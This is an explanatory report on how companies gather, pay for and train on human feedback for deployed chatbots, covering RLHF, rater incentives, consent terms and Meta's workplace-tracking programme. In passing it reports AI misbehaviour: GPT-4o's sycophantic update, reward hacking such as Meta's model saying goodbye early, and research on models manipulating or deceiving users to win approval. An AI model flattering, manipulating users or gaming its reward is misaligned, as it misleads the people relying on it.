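# Human feedback on deployed AI systems: how businesses collect it, pay for it and train on it, and what goes wrong

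## What feedback on a deployed AI system is, and why companies want it

Feedback on a deployed AI system is information that a company gathers from people, once the system is in use, about how good its outputs are. The best-known deployed systems are the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They run on large language models, which are programs that write text in reply to a request. A company can use the feedback to find faults, to decide which of several versions to release, or to train the next version.

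User feedback is any reaction to an output by the person using the system. Training on it is older than chatbots. Video sites and social networks have long used clicks, views and likes to train their recommendation systems. Developers of language models at first relied on paid raters, who are hired to judge AI outputs under written guidelines. Training a model on such judgements is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Now that hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, companies have a great deal of user feedback as well.

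### From a reaction to a changed model

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot for a spreadsheet formula to add up last month's sales, and the formula adds up the wrong column. She might press the thumbs-down button. This is explicit feedback, a deliberate judgement like a survey answer or a written comment. Or she might just ask again in other words, which is implicit feedback, meaning behaviour that the company interprets as a judgement. The company may also interpret keeping an edit or continuing to chat this way. The distinction is less clear when someone types "wrong column", because she is mainly asking for a better answer rather than grading the last one. Researchers usually class such messages as implicit. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), by a team at Meta, even classes emoji reactions as implicit, although users press them on purpose and they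 count as explicit under the definition above.

When a user rates a response, the company may collect the whole conversation along with the rating. According to OpenAI's help page *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on that conversation even if the user has opted out of training. It doesn't train on business customers' data unless they opt in. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, stores the whole conversation for up to five years and removes the link to the user's ID before using it for purposes that it says include research and model training.

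One thumbs-down changes nothing by itself. The company files it as a labelled example: the conversation, the answer, and a mark of 0 for disapproval or 1 for approval. From many such examples it can train a reward model, a second model that predicts how people would judge an answer. For a conversation *x* and an answer *y*, the reward model estimates

P(approval | *x*, *y*).

This stand-in is necessary because training generates far more trial answers than users could rate. The estimate serves as the reward, the number that training adjusts the chatbot's model to increase.

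Reinforcement learning (RL) does the pushing. In the account that OpenAI gives in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model writes responses to a prompt, the reward signals rate them, and an update makes higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. User approval is one signal among several. OpenAI also lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and agreement with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. In the simplest scheme the total reward is a weighted sum,

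R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + …,

so a larger weight on user approval leaves the other signals with a smaller share of the influence.

This process changes how likely the system is to give answers that resemble the one the woman disliked, but nobody repairs the spreadsheet formula itself. The resemblance is in whatever feature the reward model happened to pick up, which might be the wrong column, but might equally be the answer's length or curt tone.

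Before releasing a new version, the company can run an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to two or more versions and compares the results. OpenAI runs such tests on a small number of users and looks at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If the new version does well and passes the other checks, it replaces the old one, and users start reacting to its answers. When training continues from that version, those answers and reactions are on-policy data, meaning they come from the version being trained. Complaints about an older version may describe mistakes that the current one no longer makes.

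### Three uses with different risks

The mildest use of feedback is finding faults. OpenAI tests new models on conversations in which users flagged factual errors. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) reports that the new model made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims than its predecessor on such conversations. OpenAI's earlier *Introducing GPT‑5.4* reports that the model's individual claims were 33% less likely to be false than those of GPT‑5.2. A mistaken complaint does little harm here, because staff can check the disputed fact before they act on it. The main weakness is that users flag only the errors they notice. The 37.3% figure may also overstate the improvement, because OpenAI does not report which model wrote the flagged answers. If the predecessor wrote them, the comparison favours the new model, since the test consists of conversations that the older model is known to have got wrong.

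When a company uses people's reactions to choose between versions, the results will usually reveal a fault that people dislike, but a fault they enjoy will improve the version's score. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT‑4o model because it had done well in A/B tests, then began to withdraw it three days later for sycophancy, meaning flattery or agreement at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. The effect of a misleading measure is still limited, because an A/B test can only pick among versions that developers have already built and can examine first.

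Training removes that limit, because RL reinforces whatever raises the reward, including behaviour that no developer proposed. Training also involves far more selection than an A/B test, which chooses once between two versions. The training runs that Han and colleagues describe took roughly 10,000 steps with 128 examples in each, and used the best of four candidate answers. That is about a million small selections, all biased in the same direction if the feedback is biased. An engineer can read the conversation behind a fault report, but there is no single place to look up a tendency acquired in training.

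### Users and paid raters

Some feedback comes from workers paid to rate a system's answers. The sociologist Antonio Casilli, in *New Report by AFP*, found that data labellers are mostly between 18 and 30, earn little for their level of education and tend to live in low-wage countries, though the industry is also recruiting in America and Europe. As models improve, companies need more people with specialist knowledge in subjects such as mathematics and chemistry. Google hires its raters through outside firms, and thousands of them correct chatbot answers in fields ranging from medicine to astrophysics, according to a Guardian report that Casilli (2025) reproduces in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*. Feedback also comes from users, who are not selected, have no contract or training for the task, and are using the system for some other purpose.

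Guidelines give a company imperfect control over what raters reward. A company can tell raters to mark down a confident falsehood or to approve a refusal to help with something dangerous, but its guidelines may also allow superficial checking or change too often to enforce consistently. *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'*, in Popular Science, reports that when Google's chatbot was still called Bard, some raters had instructions to grade answers from "current knowledge or quick web search", without a rigorous fact check. One training example concerned dosages of a blood-pressure drug. The Guardian later interviewed ten current and former employees of GlobalLogic, one of Google's contractors. An extract in Slashdot's *How thousands of 'overworked, underpaid' humans train Google's AI to seem smart* describes raters who had as little information as possible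 and guidelines that changed too fast for consistent enforcement. Ten interviews cannot establish how common these problems are, but they are a reason not to treat raters' verdicts as a gold standard.

Users and raters each see something the other misses. The woman with the spreadsheet knows what she wanted and can check the total in seconds, while a rater has to guess at both from the text. But a user asking about a drug dose probably can't judge the answer any better than a rater can, and may well judge it worse. Users also can't see some of what the system does. If a chatbot says it has booked a flight, the customer may rate it before learning that the booking failed.

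The last difference is that a model usually has more information about a user than about a rater. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, point out that a model generally has no information about the rater who will judge its answer. Training can then teach it only tricks that work on raters on average. Raters who hold the conversation themselves are an exception, since they reveal something about who they are. With a user, the model has the conversation and often much more. GPT‑5.5 Instant, for example, can draw on past chats, files and, if the user connects it, Gmail. This information makes answers more useful to that user, but it can also make them better at winning the user's approval.

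This matters because some user feedback is gameable, meaning that a system can make it positive in ways that harm or mislead the person giving it. Williams and colleagues give four reasons why ratings go wrong. People like answers that support their biases, they rate before the harm has had time to appear, they do not see or understand everything the chatbot did, and a few deliberately reward bad behaviour. Several of these reasons also apply to raters, but raters do not have to live with the results of the advice they grade, and they seldom have a personal stake in hearing that they were right.

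### Why companies want feedback from users

The first reason companies want user feedback is that it saves money. Raters need wages and managers, whereas user feedback is free to the provider, as Williams and colleagues note, and keeps arriving for as long as people use the product. It could also help companies tailor answers to each individual. It is less clear whether user feedback is good enough to train on. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) offers a rough comparison. Training on colloquial, user-style comments produced a score of 32.8 on a set of mathematics tests, 2.5 points below training on precise, reviewer-style comments but 5.8 points above the untrained starting model. A language model wrote both kinds of comment, so the experiment doesn't show how feedback from real customers and real professionals would differ.

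Feedback from users also concerns the tasks that people bring to the system. Paid raters cannot easily invent the half-explained request of someone whose code has just failed. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) trained models on the follow-up messages in 14,000 real conversations, without any ratings. One model of eight billion parameters improved on every benchmark they ran, including from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general answer quality. A smaller model also improved on that test but did worse on hard mathematics and coding prompts.

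User feedback would be worth little if models could find the same errors unaided. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tested this in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They corrupted each of 500 good answers in four different ways and asked two models to improve the faulty versions, with and without a simulated user's comment. The larger model fixed 95.6% of the errors with the comment and 86.3% without it; the smaller one fixed 77.9% with it and 42.7% without. Both models also did better with comments when tested on 1,000 from real conversations. The larger model's rate was 89% with the comment and 70% without, and the smaller one's was 53% with it and 26% without. The results for planted errors are more reliable, because the AI judge that decided whether each revision had dealt with the complaint agreed well with humans on those errors (a Cohen's kappa of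 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement) but poorly on the real conversations (0.24).

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) had found less benefit: training on the content of users' comments helped on short, human-designed questions but not on longer, more complex ones. Don-Yehiya and colleagues blame the way researchers measure success. When the larger model had fixed a planted error only with the comment's help, an AI judge preferred the corrected answer to the uncorrected one just 54.6% of the time, so an evaluation that relies on such judges will miss much of the benefit. That may explain part of the disagreement. Another part is surely that many comments express personal preferences rather than point out mistakes, as when someone asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan. A model that sorted the real feedback classified only 47.9% of it as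 something that should apply to everyone who asks the same question.

Han and colleagues at Meta make a stronger claim, that paid raters may be the wrong judges. RLHF relies on the assumption that expert annotators represent the people who use the product. Han and colleagues argue that this assumption breaks down at massive scale, because users have goals, contexts and values that the annotators often do not share. The argument is reasonable, but their results support it only in part, because scores from their helpfulness model, trained on raters' judgments, and their approval model, trained on users' feedback, generally rose together. When raters and users disagree, users are not always the better judges, because they tend not to reward a refusal even when refusing was right.

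The plainest reason companies want feedback is commercial, because user reactions track satisfaction and satisfied customers come back. In Meta's data, when the share of thumbs-up ratings on a person's first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the person was still active in the second week were 5% higher. The same increase in thumbs-down ratings went with 7% lower odds. These correlations do not show that changing a model to earn more thumbs-up ratings would retain more users. But they do explain why the signal appeals to businesses that depend on subscriptions or advertising and whose managers watch engagement, meaning how often, how long or how much people use the product. Competitors have the same incentive. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society cites a study by Jennifer King and her team in which six leading US companies fed users' inputs back into their models to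 improve capabilities and win market share.

### The gap between a measure and its goal

A company wants customers to have their problems solved but cannot observe that directly, so it has to pick something it can count. In an invented example, a shop's support bot handles 1,000 conversations a week. The shop compares two versions of the bot by counting closed conversations, which are those that end without a human agent stepping in.

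| Outcome | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Bot solves the problem | 600 | 550 |
| Customer gives up | 150 | 350 |
| Human agent takes over | 250 | 100 |
| **Closed conversations** | **750** | **900** |

Version B asks for the order number a third time and makes the link to a human agent hard to find. It solves fewer problems than version A but scores 15 percentage points higher, because closed conversations include both solved problems and abandoned ones, and the shop wants only the first. The measure may have looked sound for years, since closed conversations and solved problems would have risen together as long as developers improved the bot by teaching it about refunds and deliveries. Once the shop starts choosing versions by the count itself, the count becomes a less reliable sign of solved problems, because wearing customers down may be easier than helping them.

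The result depends on how the shop uses this feedback. If it reads closed conversations only to look for faults, someone may notice the customers giving up. If it uses the count in an A/B test, it releases version B. If it uses the count as a reward, training can arrive at the third request for the order number by trial and error, without anyone designing version B. This is called reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. In a real case, Meta's team trained a model partly on heart-emoji "Love" reactions, and the model began to say goodbye in conversations that were not over.

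The shop could ask customers at the end of each chat whether the bot had solved their problem. That would measure something closer to the goal, though the customers who gave up are probably the least likely to stay and answer.

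## How feedback is collected from customers and employees

The shop's question at the end of a chat is a survey, one of several ways to find out what people think of an AI system's answers. Both explicit and implicit feedback give the company a record of a small act, such as a click or a deleted sentence, that someone has to interpret.

### Asking for a verdict

A survey records a score or a yes or no. Customers tend to score the whole experience, but the company takes a good score to mean that the bot did well. Someone who asks for a refund after the deadline and gets a polite, correct refusal may give one star because she dislikes the refund policy. If the company trains on that rating, it teaches the bot to be vague about the policy.

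A thumbs rating applies to a single answer, so it is easier to interpret than a survey, but it doesn't record the user's reason. A thumbs-down becomes a 0 in the training data whether the user pressed it because the answer was false, true but unwelcome, or just slow to appear.

Messaging apps record which emoji a user attaches to which message, and developers can count a heart as approval. But people also send a heart to end a conversation without typing anything. This may be why Meta's model began saying goodbye too early after it was trained on "Love" reactions.

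In a side-by-side choice, the product shows two answers to the same request and records which one the user picks. This avoids one weakness of ratings, which is that some users rate everything harshly, because even those users have to pick one of the two. The company treats the chosen answer as the better one, which is often reasonable, but the choice doesn't show whether either answer was good. Both might recommend a dangerous dose of a drug.

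Written reports, which users send through a form or a bug button, contain the most detail and take staff the longest to read. Users describe what they saw and often can't see the cause, so a company can be wrong to treat a report as the description of a fault. If a user writes "It ignored my spreadsheet," the model might have misread the file or the upload might have failed, and retraining the model would help only with a misreading.

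### Inferring a verdict from behaviour

Most users usually don't press any of these buttons, so companies also look at what people do with an answer. For example, when a user clicks the button to generate another answer to the same request, the product records the click and both answers, and the developer may assume that the user rejected the original. That is a fair guess if the user asked for a train time, but someone looking for a cat name may like every list and keep clicking to see more names.

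Writing and coding assistants can record what users do with their output. GitHub, a site owned by Microsoft where programmers store and share code, runs an assistant called Copilot that suggests code as they type. GitHub may train on data that includes the suggestions users accept or modify, the code around the cursor and how users move between files. Whether a programmer keeps or deletes a suggestion is an imperfect sign of its quality, because programmers also accept rough suggestions as a starting point and rewrite them, or keep a suggestion for months before they find the bug in it.

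GitHub trained Copilot's models on data from Microsoft employees and reports "meaningful improvements", including higher acceptance rates in multiple languages, but gives no figures. This evidence is hard to assess because a model trained on what programmers accept should produce more suggestions that they accept, whether or not the code is better. A count of the bugs later found in accepted code would be more convincing.

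A user's follow-up message may contain a correction. If she asked for euros and then replies "No, in euros", the developer learns what the answer should have been. If she hadn't asked for euros, she has only added a preference. Telling the two apart requires reading the earlier conversation. A large chatbot has too many conversations for people to read, so a model has to do it, and it makes mistakes.

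Customer-support systems also record when a conversation passes to a human agent, and a manager may count each transfer as a failure by the bot. That seems fair when a customer has forgotten a password, but if a bank card has been stolen, a quick transfer may be the best thing the bot can do. Penalising all transfers has the same effect as the shop's count of closed conversations.

### Feedback from inside an organisation

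Companies can also use their own staff as test users. GitHub, for example, has used data from Microsoft employees for training and has said that it will add data from its own employees. Staff are easy to reach and can explain what they meant, but they are a narrow sample. GitHub seems to accept this, since it argues that data from outside developers would improve Copilot for a more diverse range of uses.

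When a business buys an AI assistant for its workers, their ratings go to the company that makes it, and the employer may control whether they can rate answers. According to the business version of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, Anthropic does not normally train on conversations from products such as Claude for Work, but it may do so when someone rates an answer. The owner of a Team or Enterprise plan can remove the rating buttons with a setting called "Rate chats". Until the owner does so, an employee who pastes in a confidential contract and rates a bad summary of it can make the contract available for training.

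Feedback sharing is off by default for developers who build on OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs* explains that an owner of the organisation has to enable it, for all projects or selected ones. Members then see a thumbs-down button in the Playground, a page for trying out models. After clicking it, they can send OpenAI their feedback and the conversation up to that point, including uploaded files. The organisation also confirms that it has permission to share the data. An owner is more likely than other members to know what client contracts allow, but requiring an owner to opt in probably also reduces the feedback OpenAI receives.

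The most informative feedback at work is a correction by someone who knows the job. Suppose a doctor uses an assistant to draft a letter and changes the dose before sending it. Her edit supplies both the wrong answer and the right one, whereas a thumbs-down would only mark the draft as bad. But a developer who compares the two versions can't tell whether the assistant made a mistake or the doctor had just seen a new blood test result that the assistant didn't have. Such corrections may also never reach the developer. For example, OpenAI does not train on anything from ChatGPT for Healthcare workspaces by default.

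According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, human reviewers read some of users' chats with Gemini. They mark inaccurate, harmful or low-quality answers and suggest better ones, which Google uses to improve its models.

People who give feedback care who can see it. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside firms, and Anthropic removes both the user's and the customer's IDs from feedback given through business accounts. Google leaves the activity settings on work and school accounts to the organisation's administrator, and employees may not be able to see how long their chats are stored. Employees may criticise an assistant less if they suspect that the manager who chose it can read their complaints.

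### What users agree to

Whether a company may train on a conversation depends mainly on the type of account. The table gives the main terms at four providers in autumn 2026.

| Provider | Personal accounts | Business accounts | What a rating sends | How long the provider keeps chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Trains on chats unless the user opts out | No training by default | The whole conversation | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days |
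| Anthropic (Claude) | Trains on chats if the user allows it | No training by default, except on rated chats | The whole conversation | Up to 30 days after deletion; up to 5 years for rated chats and training data |
| Google (Gemini) | May use chats to improve its AI while "Keep activity" is on | The administrator controls the settings | With "Keep activity" off, the last 24 hours of chats | 18 months by default; up to 3 years for chats that reviewers have read |
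| GitHub (Copilot) | Trains on interactions unless the user opts out | No training | The rating, as part of the interaction data | For chats on github.com, the life of the account |

On personal plans, the setting that controls training on ordinary conversations also controls most implicit feedback, since a follow-up message is part of the conversation. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* calls this setting "Improve the model for everyone", and it is on by default for the Free, Plus and Pro plans. Turning it off applies to new conversations but not to ones the user rates, so a user who opts out and then rates one answer as bad gives OpenAI more data than a user who opts out and rates nothing.

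Google collects even more from users who have switched off "Keep activity". When one of them submits feedback, Google may take their last 24 hours of chats as context, including any uploads and connected-app data in those chats. Someone who reports a bad recipe in the evening may also send Google a hospital letter from their email that they asked Gemini about that morning. Trained staff review the feedback, and Google can keep what they have reviewed for three years. Anthropic takes only the rated conversation. According to the consumer version of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, it also leaves out the raw contents of connected services such as Google Drive, unless the user has copied them into the chat.

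Anthropic does not combine a rating with the user's other conversations. This protects her privacy, but it also prevents the company from connecting a thumbs-up for some financial advice with a chat three weeks later in which she describes losing money on it. To detect delayed harm through feedback, a company would need a long-term record of each user, which many users would rather it didn't have.

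Changing one setting does not always keep all of a user's data out of training. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a separate setting for sharing the wider environment it works in. OpenAI may also train on personal accounts' sessions in Daybreak, its program for sensitive cybersecurity work, even when the user has turned training off. It says this is to strengthen safeguards against misuse. Anthropic makes a similar exception for conversations it flags for safety review, which it may use to train models for its safeguards team.

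Withdrawing permission or deleting chats later has limited effect. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* explains that when a user withdraws permission, the company stops using her earlier chats for future training, but leaves them in training runs already under way and in finished models. Google keeps chats that reviewers have read even after the user deletes her own copy. OpenAI removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days, unless it keeps them for legal reasons or has stripped them of identifying details.

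GitHub's terms changed twice in 2026. Since 24 April, it has trained on data from the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans unless users opt out. Users who had already refused to share data for product improvements remain opted out. ITPro's *Four things you need to know about GitHub's AI model training policy* adds that student and teacher accounts are exempt. GitHub may share the data with Microsoft but not with outside providers of AI models. In August, GitHub (2026) announced that it would merge its chat and agent services no earlier than 28 September. After the merger, it would keep chats on github.com for the life of the account instead of 28 days. Users who refuse the merged service lose access to Copilot on the website and in the mobile app.

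People consent to all of these arrangements, but only weakly. Someone who presses thumbs-down is thinking about the bad answer, and probably not about a help page that explains what other data the click sends.

### Meta's Model Capability Initiative

In April 2026, Meta announced a tool called the Model Capability Initiative (MCI) that would record how its US employees used their work computers. According to Entrepreneur's *This Makes Me Super Uncomfortable*, which draws on reporting by Reuters and Business Insider, MCI logged keystrokes, mouse movements and click locations, and took periodic screenshots. It covered contractors as well as full-time staff, and ran in approved apps and websites such as Gmail, Google Chat and the code editor VS Code. Meta said it would use the data only to train AI models, not to assess anyone's performance. Customers who dislike a company's terms can change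 a setting or stop using the product, but when a Meta employee asked how to opt out of MCI, Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, replied that there was no such option on a work laptop.

Meta was trying to build agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, but its models still handled dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts poorly. Biometric Update's *Meta tracks employee keystroke data for agentic AI model training* quotes an internal announcement that said Meta needed to train its models on "real examples" of people doing everyday tasks.

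Recordings like these are demonstrations, and they differ from feedback because they contain no judgement of an AI's output. Meta has not described its training method, but in the standard one, imitation learning, the developer adjusts the model to raise

P(*a* | *s*),

where *s* is what was on the screen and *a* is what the employee did next. This is not the probability of approval that a reward model estimates, and the difference affects what can go wrong. A model that learns by imitation copies people's bad habits along with their good ones. If an employee hunts through three menus to find a setting, nothing in the recording marks the detour as a mistake. But the model also has no one's approval to win, so this kind of training gives it no reason to flatter anybody.

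MCI may also have collected some feedback. The approved apps included Metamate, Meta's internal AI assistant, so the recordings could show employees reading its answers and then copying, correcting or ignoring them. Meta could use these reactions as implicit feedback, although MCI's stated purpose was to teach models how people operate software.

Employees objected at once. *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026) reported that more than 1,500 had signed a petition against the tool by 3 June, and the total later passed 1,800. They worried that MCI would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details. Some also feared that they were training their own replacements, and Meta's 8,000 job cuts in May probably added to that fear. One employee used Claude to analyse MCI's log files and concluded that the tool also captured clipboard activity,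 code changes and the websites people visited. Managers disputed the analysis but, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta Isn't Scrapping Its Controversial Employee Tracking Programme*, gave no detailed technical explanation.

The law gave the protesters little help. According to TechTarget's *Meta's AI training with keystrokes*, some American states, including California, Connecticut and Delaware, require employers to give written notice of electronic monitoring. That does not give employees a right to refuse it. Under the European Union's data protection law, regulators rarely regard an employee's consent as freely given, presumably because it is hard to say no to an employer. Meta limited MCI to staff in the United States.

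Stephane Kasriel, a vice president in Meta's AI division, told staff in a June memo that they could now pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and ask for an exemption. An employee can pause it before opening her bank statement, but she has to remember to do so each time, and she can't anticipate a colleague's unexpected message about his divorce. The petition's supporters said the changes fell short and demanded that Meta scrap MCI altogether.

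The immediate cause of the shutdown was a security failure. Bosworth had told a cybersecurity engineer who asked how Meta would protect the data that it was "tightly controlled". NDTV's *Meta Was Collecting Employee Data To Train Its AI* reports that in late June another engineer discovered that people across the company could access the data, including private conversations, and that Meta switched MCI off within hours. Washenko (2026), in *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program*, reported the pause on 22 June. Access inside the company matters a good deal to employees because their colleagues are the people most likely to recognise them in a recording.

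Meta had not restarted MCI by mid-September, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). The company describes the programme as suspended rather than cancelled, and has indicated that participation would be optional if it resumed. It has not explained what it did with the recordings. In July a manager said that Meta had not used them to train its latest models, while Bosworth told a staff meeting that the data had been more useful than expected. Both statements could be true if researchers used the data only in experiments, but the recorded employees cannot check this.

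## What people are offered for feedback, and how it changes their answers

Most people who press a thumbs button get nothing in return. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Tahaei, 2026) describes a study, done with eBay, of the feedback tools companies now use. The tools were often hard to find and unclearly worded, and their designers had often paid little attention to what users gain by responding.

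Some companies offer prizes, free use or cash for feedback, and paid raters work for wages. Any of these rewards can bring in more feedback without making it more accurate, because people only have to do whatever earns the reward.

### Prizes and bounties

OpenAI opened a feedback contest on 30 November 2022, the day it released ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Feedback Contest* (2022), up to twenty people could each win $500 in credits for its API, the paid service through which developers use its models. Users entered by reporting harmful or untruthful outputs before the end of the year. Three OpenAI employees judged the reports, giving equal weight to whether a report clarified risks in ordinary, non-adversarial use, whether it was new, and whether it suggested ways to hear from more people. Entrants could send any number of reports but win only once.

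The prizes totaled at most $10,000, and because judges read the entries, no one could win just by sending a lot of them. But a prize for novelty gives people less reason to report common errors. Someone who notices that ChatGPT gets a common tax deadline wrong has little chance of winning, since other people have probably reported it too. Yet a common error may harm more people than a strange one. A company can learn from these reports that a fault exists, but they are a poor guide to how often it occurs.

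A bounty pays for each confirmed finding. Inquirer Technology's *How To Join ChatGPT Bug Bounty Program* reported that OpenAI's scheme for security flaws initially paid $200 to $6,500 per flaw, depending on severity, and that the maximum reward was $20,000. Engineers can usually reproduce a security flaw, so the company seldom has to pay for a false report. Unsafe advice is harder to price because someone has to judge how harmful it is. OpenAI has also paid for ideas. MSPoweruser's *With OpenAI Preparedness Challenge, you can win API credits worth $25,000* describes a competition for new ways to prevent catastrophic misuse of AI.

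An employer that wants staff to report an AI assistant's faults faces a similar choice. A bonus for every report encourages trivial ones, while a monthly prize for the best report gives most employees little reason to bother. Public thanks costs almost nothing, but employees may not want it if their report shows that their manager bought a bad product.

### Yupp's market for ratings

Yupp, a start-up that launched in June 2025 with $33 million from investors, tried to build a business on paying ordinary users for feedback. Its site showed at least two answers to each prompt, from different companies' models, and asked the user which was better and why. Yupp sold the resulting data to AI developers. Users spent credits to run prompts and earned credits by rating the answers, so they could use models without paying for the subscriptions those models normally require. They could also exchange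 credits for money. SiliconANGLE's *Yupp launches with $33M to build crypto-incentivized AI evaluation platform* (2025) reported that higher-quality feedback would earn more credits.

In Tom's Guide's *This AI chatbot pays per prompt*, a reporter who tried Yupp could see much less of a link between quality and pay. After each rating she got a scratch card, usually worth between 0 and 250 credits. A thousand credits were worth a dollar, and Yupp capped payouts at $10 a day and $50 a month. She made $6 in about 30 minutes. If no card paid more than 250 credits and she had no other bonuses, that took at least 24 ratings, or one every 75 seconds, including the time to write a prompt and read two answers.

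She also noticed that she earned more when she selected more of the reasons on offer, which included clarity, depth and factual accuracy. One person's impression doesn't establish how Yupp calculated its rewards, which seemed partly random to her. But any user who forms the same impression has a reason to tick every box, including "factual accuracy", whether or not they checked the facts.

Yupp's chief executive, Pankaj Gupta, acknowledged that one user's feedback might be unreliable but argued that data from millions of users would create powerful signals. More data helps when users' errors point in different directions, because they tend to cancel out, but it does not correct a habit that most users share. If most people in a hurry choose the longer answer because it looks thorough, a million ratings will only make the developer more confident that longer answers are better.

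Yupp announced its closure on 31 March 2026, when it had more than 1.3 million users and several AI labs as paying customers. In *Paid to use AI*, an issue of the start-up newsletter Failory, Nico explains that labs had begun to spend their money on specialist raters, and that the industry was moving from chatbots to agents, for which a choice between two written answers is less informative. Gupta said the company would return its remaining money to investors, according to a news report that Infinity Compliance reposted. Neither account gives careless ratings as a reason for the closure, but the labs' preference for specialists suggests that they did not think many cheap opinions could replace expertise.

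### What raters earn by hurrying

Researchers often hire raters through websites that offer short online jobs. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) recruited people on one such site, Prolific, to compare answers that drew on their personal details, and reports paying $14 an hour for a task of about half an hour. The researchers collected 972 preference judgements and, after filtering for quality, kept 821 from 87 participants. Wages for those 87 people come to about $609, or 74 cents per usable judgement, excluding any fees or payments to people whose work was discarded.

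Other projects pay by the piece. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) paid six workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk about $1.05 for each set of 13 texts they ranked, or about 8 cents a text. The workers needed an approval rate of at least 99% on earlier jobs. That requirement is also an incentive, because a few rejected jobs can shut a worker out of later ones.

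A rater paid by the hour has no reason to rush, but she earns the same whether or not she concentrates. Piece rates reward speed, sometimes heavily. If a company pays $0.10 for each yes-or-no rating, a rater who guesses in 5 seconds completes 720 ratings and earns $72 an hour, while one who reads for 60 seconds earns $6 an hour.

The company could respond by mixing in items whose correct answers it already knows. Let these be 10% of all items, and let each miss cost the rater $2. If *a* is her accuracy on the known items, her average pay per item is

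$0.10 − 0.10 × (1 − *a*) × $2.

On average, a rater who guesses now earns nothing, while one who is 95% accurate earns $0.09 an item. The table also includes two strategies that a rater might discover on her own.

| Strategy | Average time per item | Accuracy on known items | Hourly pay without checks | Hourly pay with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 5 seconds | 50% | $72.00 | $0.00 |
| Skim | 15 seconds | 70% | $24.00 | $9.60 |
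| Read everything | 60 seconds | 95% | $6.00 | $5.40 |
| Spot the known items and guess the rest | 10.5 seconds | 95% | – | $30.86 |

The checks have stopped pure guessing, but skimming still pays better than reading. Raising the penalty to $3 would fix that, because the skimmer would then earn $2.40 an hour and the careful reader $5.10. But honest raters would also lose more money when the company's answer key is wrong, and the higher penalty would not deter a rater who can recognise the checks.

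### Checks with known answers

Researchers call these known items golden questions. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) studies a contract that pays raters a base wage plus a bonus if they do well enough on them. Its analysis leads to two requirements. A golden question needs an answer that nearly everyone would agree on, since a rater who misses a question that splits people evenly may just have a different opinion. It should also look like all the other questions, which defeats the last strategy in the table.

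To find suitable questions, the team used a reward model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, and picked the pairs on which its predictions were most certain. On most of six datasets, the model's predictions matched the human verdict for more than 90% of the pairs in the most certain tenth. This method is cheap, but the old reward model's predictions then partly determine which raters count as good. If the model is confidently wrong, for example about a long, polished answer that contains a false claim, a rater who spots the falsehood loses her bonus. The team suggests having human experts review the selected questions, which would catch some of these cases.

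An experiment with 90 raters on Prolific compared the golden questions with a common kind of attention check that tells the rater which answer to choose, such as "Please select the first option". For each kind of check, it measured the gap in accuracy on the ordinary questions between raters who got every check right and raters who missed at least one. The gap was larger with the golden questions. This supports using golden questions to identify careful raters. It is weaker evidence that a bonus makes raters more careful, because the raters who passed may have been careful to begin with.

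Adding more checks helps less than one might expect. A rater's score becomes a more accurate measure of her effort, but she can also judge more precisely how little effort will earn the bonus. Using too few checks is also risky, because the same questions keep coming up and raters who compare notes can learn to recognise them. The team recommends between a few tens and a hundred checks.

Some judgements have no correct answer, such as which of two birthday poems is better. For these, the company can show a rater the same pair twice and check whether she makes the same choice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* included 75 such repeats. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) model a rater who sometimes judges carefully and otherwise picks at random, and propose using her self-consistency to estimate how often she does each. The model leaves out raters who follow a quick rule.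 A rater who always picks the longer answer will be consistent every time, and so will one who always picks the answer on the left, unless the company swaps the order.

The same paper compares two ways of turning a check into pay. One is a bonus for passing a threshold, and the other is linear pay, which rises steadily with the rater's measured quality. The authors calculate how far each leaves the company from an ideal in which it could observe the rater's care directly. With *n* checked items, and for a given kind of check, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to

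1 / √(*n* log *n*) with a bonus, and 1 / *n* with linear pay.

Going from 100 checks to 400 would therefore cut the shortfall by a little over half with a bonus and by three quarters with linear pay. The bonus came out ahead in an earlier model by other economists, but people in that model could choose only among a few fixed levels of effort. Raters can usually reduce their effort by small amounts, as the skimmer in the table does. Extra care earns nothing once a rater is past the threshold for a bonus, whereas linear pay keeps rewarding it.

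Continued access to paid work can also be a reward. Google pays people in Google Play credits for answering surveys, but *Redeem rewards* explains that some surveys pay nothing and exist partly to measure the quality of respondents. Google says answering truthfully is the best way to keep receiving surveys and credits.

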